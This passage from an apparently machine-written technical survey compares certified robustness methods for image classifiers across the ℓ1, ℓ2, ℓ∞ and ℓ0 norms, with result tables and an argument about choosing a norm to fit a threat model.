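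The inputs that activate the same neurons in a ReLU network form a polytope, and the network's scores are affine functions of the input within it. Croce and Hein compute the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances from the image to every face of its polytope and to every decision boundary. They use the smallest ℓ1 distance as ε1 and the smallest ℓ∞ distance as ε∞, and the formula gives a valid ℓ2 radius for the whole network.

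If the gradient g of the score gap is bounded everywhere in both ℓ1 and ℓ∞, it is also bounded in ℓ2, because ‖g‖₂² ≤ ‖g‖₁ · ‖g‖∞ at every point. The decision boundary does not need to be flat. This inequality does not improve the bound for an ℓ∞-distance net, because its gradient has a single non-zero entry and so has the same size in every norm.

Convex hulls also help against attackers who may change a few pixels by any amount. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) shows that the hull of these attacks is the intersection of a box and a stretched ℓ1 ball. In high dimension the stretched ball has almost the same volume as the hull, but it gives much looser bounds. Suppose three pixels may change, and the three largest effects that single pixels can have on a linear score are 5, 1 and 1. The score can then move by up to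 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 over the hull and up to 3 × 5 = 15 over the stretched ball. Using the hull made an existing exact verifier 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest benchmarks.

### Training for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ together

The hull formula is useful only if the affine region around an image is large enough. Croce and Hein's training method, MMR-Universal, enlarges these regions. It penalises the network when a face of the region or a decision boundary is closer to a training image than a target distance, with separate targets for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distance. It has no ℓ2 penalty, because guarantees in ℓ1 and ℓ∞ together already imply one in ℓ2.

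The final test used existing verifiers that can prove robustness beyond the affine region, run separately for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The radii were 1, 0.3 and 0.1 on MNIST, and 2, 0.1 and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The table shows error over the union of the three balls, as a percentage of the first 1,000 test images. The "attack" columns count images that the network misclassified, either originally or after an attack. The "proved limit" columns also count images that the verifiers could not certify. "Provable training" is the method from *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*.

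| Training | MNIST, attack | MNIST, proved limit | CIFAR-10, attack | CIFAR-10, proved limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, all three norms | 4.9 | 100 | 57.1 | 100 |
| Provable, ℓ∞ | 4.8 | 100 | 51.9 | 100 |
| Provable, ℓ2 | 10.3 | 100 | 54.0 | 100 |
| MMR-Universal | 12.4 | 20.8 | 63.8 | 64.6 |

Croce and Hein also tested other single-norm methods on these two datasets, and none had a proved limit on error below 98%. But the attacks suggest that these limits are high largely because the verifiers failed to prove robustness that the networks had. The network with provable ℓ∞ training had an error of only 4.8% under attack on MNIST, although the verifiers could not certify any image over the whole union. MMR-Universal had the highest error under attack of the four methods on both datasets. Its advantage is that a verifier can confirm nearly all of its robustness on CIFAR-10. It also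 misclassified 47.0% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, compared with 23.3% for ordinary training.

Some of the single-norm networks were fragile under another norm. On German traffic signs, the network trained for provable ℓ∞ robustness had an error of 87.8% under ℓ1 attacks of radius 3.

Checking a network directly in another norm can certify a much larger radius than converting its existing certificate. On CIFAR-10, the verifiers certified the network with provable ℓ2 training on 50.7% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, which converts to an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.46/255. When the verifiers checked the same network directly in ℓ∞, they certified 45.3% of images at 2/255. They could not certify any image in ℓ1, so the network failed on the union of the norms.

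### Classifiers that compare distances

A nearest-prototype classifier stores a set of learned examples, called prototypes, and gives each input the class of the nearest one. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, show that measuring nearness in ℓ2 makes the classifier easy to certify in other norms. The points equally far from two prototypes v and w satisfy ‖x − v‖₂² = ‖x − w‖₂². The squared terms in x cancel, which leaves a linear equation, so the boundary is a hyperplane. If v is the nearer prototype, the distance from x to this boundary in the norm ℓq is

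(‖x − w‖₂² − ‖x − v‖₂²) / (2 · ‖w − v‖\*),

where ‖·‖\* is the dual norm of ℓq.

The cat and dog from the nearest-example network can serve again. The prototypes are (0.1, 0.3, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.9, 0.5), and the input is (0.3, 0.3, 0.5). The squared distances are 0.04 and 0.36, so the numerator is 0.32. The difference between the prototypes is (0.2, 0.6, 0), with an ℓ1 norm of 0.8, an ℓ2 norm of 0.632 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.6. The exact radii are therefore

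- 0.32/1.6 = 0.2 in ℓ∞
- 0.32/1.265 = 0.253 in ℓ2
- 0.32/1.2 = 0.267 in ℓ1.

Converting the ℓ2 radius to ℓ∞ would give 0.253/√3, or 0.146.

With many prototypes, an attacker has to bring the input closer to some rival prototype than to every prototype of the correct class. Comparing each rival with one correct prototype gives a quick lower bound on the radius. Computing the exact radius requires solving a linear programme for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ or a quadratic one for ℓ2, and both take polynomial time. Other distances make the exact problem harder, as Voráček and Hein prove for pixel values between 0 and 1.

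| Distance used by the classifier | ℓ1 attacker | ℓ2 attacker | ℓ∞ attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | NP-hard | NP-hard | polynomial |
| ℓ2 | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| ℓ∞ | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

A classifier that uses ℓ∞ distances is hard to certify exactly, even against an ℓ∞ attacker. The quick bound still works because comparing one pair of prototypes is fast under all three norms. On MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, the bound certified 78.68% of images for such a classifier, which still classified 78.86% correctly under attack.

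For an ℓ2 classifier with 4,000 prototypes, the average certified radius on MNIST was 1.96 in ℓ2, 0.16 in ℓ∞ and 11.77 in ℓ1. Converting the ℓ2 average to the other norms would give only 0.07 in ℓ∞ and 1.96 in ℓ1. The ℓ2 radius is about 12 times the ℓ∞ radius, well below the worst case of √784 = 28, probably because the differences between prototypes are far from evenly spread across the pixels, as many border pixels are black in every digit.

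The next table compares these classifiers with MMR-Universal at Croce and Hein's radii. It gives the percentage of test images certified in each norm and in all three at once.

| Classifier | Clean | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ2 prototypes | 97.3 | 96.2 | 95.6 | 85.8 | 85.8 |
| MNIST, MMR-Universal | 97.0 | 79.2 | 89.6 | 87.6 | 79.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 prototypes | 49.2 | 42.5 | 41.9 | 32.7 | 32.7 |
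| CIFAR-10, older ℓ2 prototypes | 48.6 | 42.3 | 41.5 | 35.2 | 35.2 |
| CIFAR-10, MMR-Universal | 53.0 | 36.6 | 46.4 | 36.2 | 35.4 |

Voráček and Hein did not train their classifier for several norms, yet it beats MMR-Universal on the MNIST union by 6.6 points. Its figures are exact, so they don't miss robust images as a loose bound would. An earlier bound, for example, certified 34.4% of MNIST images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58 on an older prototype classifier, while the exact calculation certified 67.1% on the same classifier.

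On CIFAR-10 the classifier has low certified accuracy, even though its certificates are calculated exactly, because it gets fewer than half of the unperturbed images right. At an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 it certifies 41.9% of images, compared with 81.7% for the largest LipNeXt. Voráček and Hein attribute the low accuracy to the ℓ2 distance between pixel values, which is a poor measure of how similar two photographs are.

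### A certificate in a perceptual metric

To improve accuracy, Voráček and Hein replaced pixel distance with LPIPS, a metric meant to match human judgements of similarity. LPIPS passes both images through a fixed neural network, here AlexNet, and compares the normalised outputs of several layers. They used the unweighted version, which is an ordinary ℓ2 distance between the two images' lists of features, so the prototype formula applies to those features.

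Accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images rose to 80.3%. At the LPIPS radius that earlier work had used for adversarial training, 40.5% of images were certified, while the earlier network had withstood attacks on only 9.8%.

This robustness did not carry over to pixel norms. Under ℓ∞ attacks, accuracy fell to 49% at 1/255, 23% at 2/255 and zero at 8/255. Under ℓ2 attacks, it was 51% at a radius of 0.14, 5% at 0.5 and zero at 1. These are successful attacks, so the classifier itself is fragile. A certificate on the features guarantees nothing about pixel changes unless there is a limit on how far they can move the features, and AlexNet has no useful limit built in. The earlier adversarially trained network had shown some robustness to other threat models, and Voráček and Hein leave open whether LPIPS robustness also generalises to them.

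### Training an ordinary network for several norms

*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) adapts certified training to several norms. Its framework, CURE, builds on an ℓ∞ method that searches for an adversarial example, places a small box around it and uses interval arithmetic to bound the loss over that box. For ℓ2, the search follows the ℓ2 gradient direction and the box is much smaller. The search region and the box are still ℓ∞ shapes, which Jiang and colleagues list as a limitation.

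The simplest versions of CURE add the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ losses, take the larger one, or use each loss on half of the images. These methods treat the two norms as separate tasks. An image that passes the check for one norm but fails the other adds nothing to certified accuracy on the union. CURE-Scratch therefore adds a penalty, called bound alignment, for differences between the output bounds under the two norms. The penalty applies only to images that already pass the check for one norm. CURE-Scratch also mixes in the part of an ordinary training update that points in a similar direction to the certified one. On CIFAR-10 at the larger radii below, taking the larger loss certified 16.8% of images on the union. Bound alignment raised this to 23.6%, and the mixed update raised it to 26.3%.

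After training, a verifier called α,β-CROWN checks each norm separately, including ℓ1, which the training does not use. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that were certified. CURE-Finetune starts from a network already trained for ℓ∞ and trains it briefly with bound alignment.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Radii 2/255, 0.25 and 0.5* | | | | | |
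| ℓ∞ only | 79.2 | 60.3 | 67.3 | 75.9 | 60.3 |
| ℓ2 only | 82.1 | 5.8 | 71.4 | 81.7 | 5.8 |
| CURE-Scratch | 76.0 | 61.2 | 67.7 | 74.6 | 61.2 |
| *Radii 8/255, 0.5 and 1* | | | | | |
| ℓ∞ only | 51.8 | 36.3 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| ℓ2 only | 78.6 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 75.8 | 0.0 |
| CURE-Scratch | 49.5 | 34.2 | 28.1 | 32.0 | 26.3 |
| CURE-Finetune | 40.2 | 30.2 | 30.8 | 34.8 | 29.3 |

At the smaller radii, multi-norm training adds little. CURE-Scratch certifies only nine more images in 1,000 than ℓ∞ training alone. The ℓ∞-trained network also certifies 67.3% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, which is 32 times the ℓ2 radius obtained by converting its ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. Dense gradients would explain this. If the gradient g has a ratio ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ of about 44, as Gaussian noise does, an ℓ∞ attack of 2/255 has the same first-order effect as an ℓ2 attack of 0.35. A network that resists the ℓ∞ attack should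 then usually resist an ℓ2 attack of 0.25.

At the larger radii, the multi-norm methods raise certified accuracy on the union from 3.5% to 29.3% (CURE-Finetune) and 26.3% (CURE-Scratch). Clean accuracy falls from 51.8% to 40.2% with CURE-Finetune, but by only 2.3 points with CURE-Scratch. Both have far lower clean accuracy than the network trained only for ℓ2, which reaches 78.6%.

It is less clear why the ℓ∞-trained network drops to 6.0% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. An ℓ2 attack of that length should do less first-order damage than an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 unless ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ is below 16, and gradients measured in other image networks have much higher ratios. The proof may be loose in ℓ2. Attacking the same network in ℓ2 would help determine whether it is.

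The ℓ2-only network certifies 56.5% of the 1,000 images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, while the largest LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of the test set at the smaller radius of 108/255 (about 0.42). Unlike LipNeXt, though, it needs a separate verifier.

On MNIST, CURE-Scratch certifies 70.5% of images under all three norms at once, at radii of 0.3 in ℓ∞, 1 in ℓ2 and 2 in ℓ1, compared with 38.5% for ℓ∞ training. The 32.0% in the paper's abstract is this gain in percentage points. On TinyImageNet, the version that splits the images between the two losses does best, at 23.5%. CURE-Scratch reaches 22.4%, a difference of only about two images in a test of 170.

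CURE also improved some guarantees outside the ℓp norms. On CIFAR-10, the average share of images certified across three sets of small rotations, shears and colour changes was 28.1% with ℓ∞ training and 32.9% with CURE-Scratch. Training for geometric changes did not bring a similar benefit for the ℓp norms. Networks trained that way certified at most 21.5% of images on the union at the smaller radii, compared with 61.2% for CURE-Scratch.

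### Tree ensembles

The choice of norm can also determine whether exact certification is practical. A decision stump compares one input value with a threshold and returns one of two numbers, and an ensemble adds the outputs of many stumps. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can change each input value independently, so a verifier can find the worst change for each value and add the effects. Under an ℓ0 limit, which caps the number of values changed, the verifier can pick the values whose changes do the most damage.

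An ℓ1 or ℓ2 limit gives the attacker one budget to divide among all the input values. Crossing each threshold uses part of the budget and lowers the score by some amount, so choosing the best set of thresholds is a knapsack problem. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees* (2020) proves that exact verification of stumps takes linear time for ℓ0 but is NP-complete for every p strictly between 0 and infinity. For those norms, it gives valid bounds that are faster to compute but may be loose.

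Ensembles of deeper trees can be hard to verify even under ℓ0, because changing one tree's output may require changing several input values. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) studies ensembles whose trees use well-separated thresholds, which makes it easier to analyse each tree's response to an attack separately. Exact verification of these ensembles is still NP-hard under ℓ0 and under ℓp for every whole number p. The paper's knapsack algorithms run in pseudo-polynomial time, so they are fast if the numbers involved are not too large.

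### One gradient for every norm

The gradient at a single image can prove robustness if the score is a convex function, because such a function never falls below its tangent plane. The classifiers in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* apply a convex network h to a simple transformation φ of the input and predict a "sensitive" class, such as malware, when the score is positive. The certified radius in any ℓp norm is

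h(φ(x)) / (Lₚ · ‖∇h(φ(x))‖\*),

where Lₚ is the Lipschitz constant of φ in ℓp and ‖·‖\* is the dual norm. In the experiments, φ lists each value's difference from the dataset average, together with the absolute value of that difference. Its Lipschitz constant is at most 2 in ℓ1, √2 in ℓ2 and 1 in ℓ∞.

A single gradient therefore gives all three radii, without a worst-case factor of √d. But the tangent plane bounds only how far the score can fall, so inputs outside the sensitive class get no certificate. This is acceptable when attackers want malware to look harmless and have no reason to make harmless software look like malware.

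A margin formula that holds in every norm is of little use in a norm where the Lipschitz constant is poorly estimated. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes a detector that uses a network's margin and an estimated Lipschitz constant to flag suspicious images. The formula carries over from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ with only a change of constant. But on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the ℓ∞ version caught every attack at 2/255 but also flagged 90.5% of clean images. The paper attributes this to the much larger Lipschitz constant in ℓ∞, which makes the estimate looser, and suggests using estimators designed for that norm.

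## How should the threat model decide the architecture?

A designer should build the network for the norm in which the expected changes are small. To find that norm, the designer has to consider how many input values the changes affect and how far each value moves.

### What each norm describes

An ℓ∞ limit describes small changes to every value at once. The simplest example is rounding: storing an image with fewer brightness levels moves each value by at most a known amount. A slight change in exposure also moves each value by a limited amount.

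An ℓ2 limit caps the sum of the squared changes to an image. An attacker may spread the changes over the whole image or concentrate them in one place. The limit suits a faint smudge or reflection that could appear anywhere.

The ℓ0 "norm" counts the changed values, whatever the size of each change. It suits dead pixels, small opaque stickers and features that are either present or absent. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) suggests ℓ0 rather than ℓ∞ for tasks with binary features.

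Researchers often use ℓ1 as a stand-in for ℓ0 because ℓ1 attacks tend to make a few large changes. But an ℓ1 limit doesn't force an attacker to do so. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) ran existing ℓ1 attacks with an added limit on the change to each value. Across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinary network, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success under limits of 32/255 or less.

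In one ImageNet test with an ℓ1 budget of 20, an attack succeeded on 89.0% of images with no limit per value and on 85.0% when each value could change by at most 4/255. Under that limit, an attacker must change at least 1,275 values to use the whole budget. Because ‖δ‖₂² ≤ ‖δ‖₁ · ‖δ‖∞, these limited perturbations have an ℓ2 length of at most 0.56, whereas the full ℓ1 ball includes perturbations of length 4.47. Since an ℓ1 budget also allows many small changes, a designer worried about a few large ones should state the threat in ℓ0.

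### Four changes to one photograph

A 224×224 colour photograph has 150,528 input values. The table compares the sizes of four changes to it with an ℓ2 certificate of 1 and an ℓ∞ certificate of 2/255.

| Change | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Within ℓ2 radius 1? | Within ℓ∞ radius 2/255? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 1/255 | 1/255 | 1.52 | 590 | no | yes |
| Half the values move by 1/255 | 1/255 | 1.08 | 295 | no | yes |
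| A 10×10 patch darkens by 0.05 | 12.75/255 | 0.87 | 15 | yes | no |
| 20 pixels turn from black to white | 1 | 7.75 | 60 | no | no |

The first row is the worst case for rounding by up to 1/255. The second is closer to what usually happens when software drops the last binary digit of every stored value, which lowers odd values by 1/255 and leaves even values unchanged. Even this smaller change is outside the ℓ2 certificate. At this resolution, changes too small to see already exceed the largest ℓ2 radius that Hu and colleagues tested on ImageNet, although *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, notes that ℓ2 distance can stay small when many pixels change slightly.

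The dark patch has the opposite result. It changes only 300 values, so its ℓ2 length is below 1 wherever it falls, but it changes each value by more than six times the ℓ∞ radius. The 20 white pixels make up 0.04% of the image and lie far outside both certificates. Changing even one pixel from black to white gives an ℓ2 length of 1.73.

### From a list of changes to a network

These calculations suggest a procedure for choosing between network families:

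1. List the changes that the network must withstand, and state how large each can be.
2. Choose the norm whose ball fits the list most closely, and set the radius by the largest change.
3. Work out the radius that each candidate family would need in its own norm.
4. Reject any family that cannot certify that radius on enough images.

The radius also needs an upper limit, because if the ball around an image contains images of another class, a network that gives the same label throughout the ball must get those images wrong. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) points out that a radius of 2 means little on its own, because it could take in every other image in a dataset or none of them.

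In step 3, the factor of √d applies only when the list includes changes to every value. Otherwise the designer can calculate the longest change directly, which often gives a much smaller target. For instance, a change of up to 0.1 in any five values has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.1 × √5, or 0.224. Treating the same threat as an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 and converting to ℓ2 would give 5.54 on CIFAR-10.

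The next table applies the procedure to images of that size.

| Changes to withstand | ℓ2 radius needed | ℓ∞ radius needed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value, by up to 2/255 | 0.435 | 2/255 | compare both families |
| Every value, by up to 8/255 | 1.74 | 8/255 | reject ℓ2-Lipschitz networks |
| Any change of ℓ2 length up to 108/255 | 108/255 | 108/255 | reject ℓ∞-native networks |
| Any five values, by up to 0.1 | 0.224 | 0.1 | prefer an ℓ2-Lipschitz network |
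| Any two pixels, by any amount | 2.45 | 1 | reject both |

To certify an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, an ℓ2-Lipschitz network would need a larger margin than any that Lai and colleagues plotted. To certify an ℓ2 radius of 108/255, an ℓ∞-native network would need an ℓ∞ certificate of 0.42, close to the ceiling of 0.5. For the five-value threat, the largest LipNeXt certifies between 68.6% and 81.7% of images at the required ℓ2 radius. SortNet certifies 40.4% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, so it can certify at most 40.4% at the larger ℓ∞ radius that this threat requires.

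At 2/255, the better network depends on how often attacks occur. The largest LipNeXt classifies 92.7% of unaltered images correctly and certifies roughly 55% after conversion. The ReLU network of Melis and colleagues classifies 79.2% correctly and certifies 65.1%. If an attacker alters a random share of the images, LipNeXt has the higher guaranteed accuracy until that share reaches about 57%.

When the procedure rejects both families, the designer needs a different kind of certificate. If an attacker can change a few pixels arbitrarily, that could be an ℓ0 verifier, such as the one Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen sped up. For text, Brau and colleagues describe Lipschitz networks that measure input changes by an extension of Levenshtein distance, so the certified radius is a number of edits.

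### Scaling the inputs

A certificate applies to the numbers that enter the network, and many systems rescale pixel values first. Standardising subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Subtracting the mean doesn't change distances, but dividing by a standard deviation of 0.244 makes every change 4.1 times larger. A certificate of 0.5 on the standardised values therefore guarantees a radius of only 0.122 in the original pixel values.

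The designer can account for this scaling by including it in the Lipschitz constant L, as Trockman and Kolter do in their rescaled network. Shirian and colleagues avoid the problem in their attacks by defining every limit on raw pixel values between 0 and 1.

If the standard deviations differ, standardising also changes the shape of the protected set. Suppose a classifier uses a person's income and age, with standard deviations of $20,000 and 12 years. An ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 on the standardised values protects against changes of up to $2,000 in income and 1.2 years in age. The spread of the training data then determines the threat model, although it has nothing to do with how far an attacker could falsify either number.

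A designer can also choose the weights to fit the threat. Suppose a camera's red and green values can be off by 1/255 and its blue values by 3/255. If the designer multiplies red and green by 3 before an ℓ∞-native network, an ℓ∞ certificate of 3/255 covers exactly these errors. Without the weighting, the network would have to withstand errors of 3/255 in all three channels to cover them.

On a 32×32 image, the longest of these camera errors has ℓ2 length √(1,024 × (1 + 1 + 9))/255, or about 106/255. This is just inside 108/255, the radius usually used to test ℓ2-Lipschitz networks. If the designer had first rounded the threat up to 3/255 in every channel, the network would have needed a certified radius of about 166/255.

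Shrinking an image is another form of scaling. If each new value is an average of old ones, a change of at most 1/255 per value stays at most 1/255, so an ℓ∞ certificate on the smaller image also holds for the original. Averaging 2×2 blocks at least halves the ℓ2 length of any change, so an ℓ2 certificate of 0.5 on the smaller image gives a certificate of 1 on the original. The distances between images of different classes shrink too, so shrinking alone doesn't make the task easier.

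### Checking a claim about several norms

Every ℓ2 certificate converts to some ℓ∞ radius, however small, so saying that a network is "also robust in ℓ∞" conveys almost no information. To make a useful claim, researchers need to give the radius in each norm and state whether they certified it directly or converted it. They also need to compare the network with one built for each norm, because a converted certificate is easy to beat.

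Attacks in each norm show how much robustness a loose proof might be missing, but they must stay within the radius under test. Carlini and colleagues describe a defence claimed to be robust up to an ℓ2 distance of 1.5. An adversarial example with an ℓ∞ norm below 0.1 is useful to know about, but it does not refute that claim. On CIFAR-10, such a perturbation could have an ℓ2 length of up to 5.5. A perturbation is guaranteed to fall within the claimed distance only if its ℓ∞ norm is below 6.9/255.

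Voráček and Hein claim that their ℓ2 prototype classifier has better guarantees for multiple norms than Croce and Hein's network. They certified each norm directly, and their radii are exact, so testing with attacks would give no further information about robustness. The claim holds on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, where Croce and Hein's network certifies slightly more images in all three norms.

Even on MNIST, SortNet, which is built for ℓ∞, certifies 98.1% of the digits at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, 12 percentage points more than the prototype classifier. The prototype classifier is therefore a good choice when the threat model includes all three norms, but a poor one for ℓ∞ alone.

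Jiang and colleagues also base their claims for CURE on direct certificates. At the smaller CIFAR-10 radii, CURE-Scratch comes close to the specialists. It certifies about four points fewer in ℓ∞ than the network of Melis and colleagues, and about one point fewer in ℓ2 than the largest LipNeXt does at a slightly larger radius. At the larger radii, covering several norms lowers certified accuracy much more, and CURE-Scratch certifies only half as many images in ℓ2 as a network trained for ℓ2 alone.

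### Do ℓp balls describe real attackers?

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues call ℓ∞ the "more critical (realistic)" setting. Goodfellow's lecture notes, *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), give a reason to prefer it. A threat model assumes that every image in the ball should have the same label, so under a good norm, a noisy copy of a digit should be closer to the original than a different digit is.

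One of Goodfellow's examples is a 3 and a 7 that differ in only 63 pixels. Their distance is 4.86 in ℓ2 and 1.0 in ℓ∞. Changing all 784 pixels of the 3 by 0.3 produces a noisy 3 at a distance of 8.4 in ℓ2 but only 0.3 in ℓ∞. The original 3 is therefore closer to the 7 than to the noisy 3 in ℓ2, and also in ℓ0 and ℓ1. In ℓ∞ it is closer to the noisy 3, as it should be. Goodfellow adds that uniform noise is an unfavourable example for the other norms and that ℓ0 and ℓ1 can do better in other cases. For the dark patch on the photograph, ℓ2 fits better than ℓ∞.

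Other researchers doubt that any of these norms tracks human perception. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, asked 399 people to label small images. Some saw originals, some saw images altered to fool only a network, and some saw images altered to fool people as well. The two kinds of alteration were about the same size in the chosen norm.

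| Size of the change | Originals | Meant to fool a network | Meant to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ0, 4–5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The figures are the share of labels that people got right. Two changes of the same size can have very different effects on a viewer. But the study's ℓ2 distance is 14 times the largest radius usually tested on CIFAR-10, and its ℓ∞ distance is three times 8/255. The results are a reason not to extend certified radii that far, and they don't settle whether the smaller balls used today have the same problem. Sharif and colleagues accept that fooling people may be impossible at lower thresholds.

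The norms also exclude changes that people barely notice. Sharif and colleagues found that two slightly rotated and shifted CIFAR-10 images were at ℓ2 distances of at least 15.8 and ℓ∞ distances of at least 0.87 from the originals. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that networks hardened against ℓ∞ attacks remain vulnerable to small rotations, and argues that any one simply defined type of perturbation is probably insufficient. Perceptual metrics are an alternative, but the classifier that Voráček and Hein certified in LPIPS was fragile under pixel norms.

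A more basic objection is that real attackers seldom need subtle changes. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop or re-film the picture, because viewers will put up with it. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. Spammers make their images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to.

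Neither an ℓ2 nor an ℓ∞ certificate helps much against these attackers, and both usually lower accuracy on unaltered images. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that designers should accept this loss in a stop-sign classifier to make it robust to tiny changes.

An ℓ2 certificate still rules out every attack within its converted ℓ∞ radius, so Cullen and colleagues go too far when they say that an attacker who works in another norm can negate any ℓp certificate. Beyond that radius, their theorem shows only that the proof no longer applies, and an attack may or may not exist. Their worry that people who hear the word "guarantee" may drop other safeguards is harder to dismiss, and they expect this false security to outweigh the partial protection.

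The usual defence of ℓp balls is that they are a minimum test. Carlini and colleagues hold that a model that is not robust within the ball will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks, though they agree that robustness within it does not imply robustness to those attacks. ℓp balls are also precisely defined, which makes progress measurable. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025), a position paper, calls ℓp robustness a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved, and argues that the newer problems with language models are harder even to define.

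The minimum-test argument is strongest when the attacker can make every change in the ball. Anyone who can upload an image file can alter all its pixel values by a few levels or darken a small patch, so a network should pass both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 tests. The argument is weaker for an attacker who can only put stickers on a road sign, because that person cannot set individual pixel values in the camera's image.

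Rounding and sensor errors occur without an attacker, and the norm ball can literally describe the possible errors. Random testing is a poor substitute for a certificate in such cases. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.
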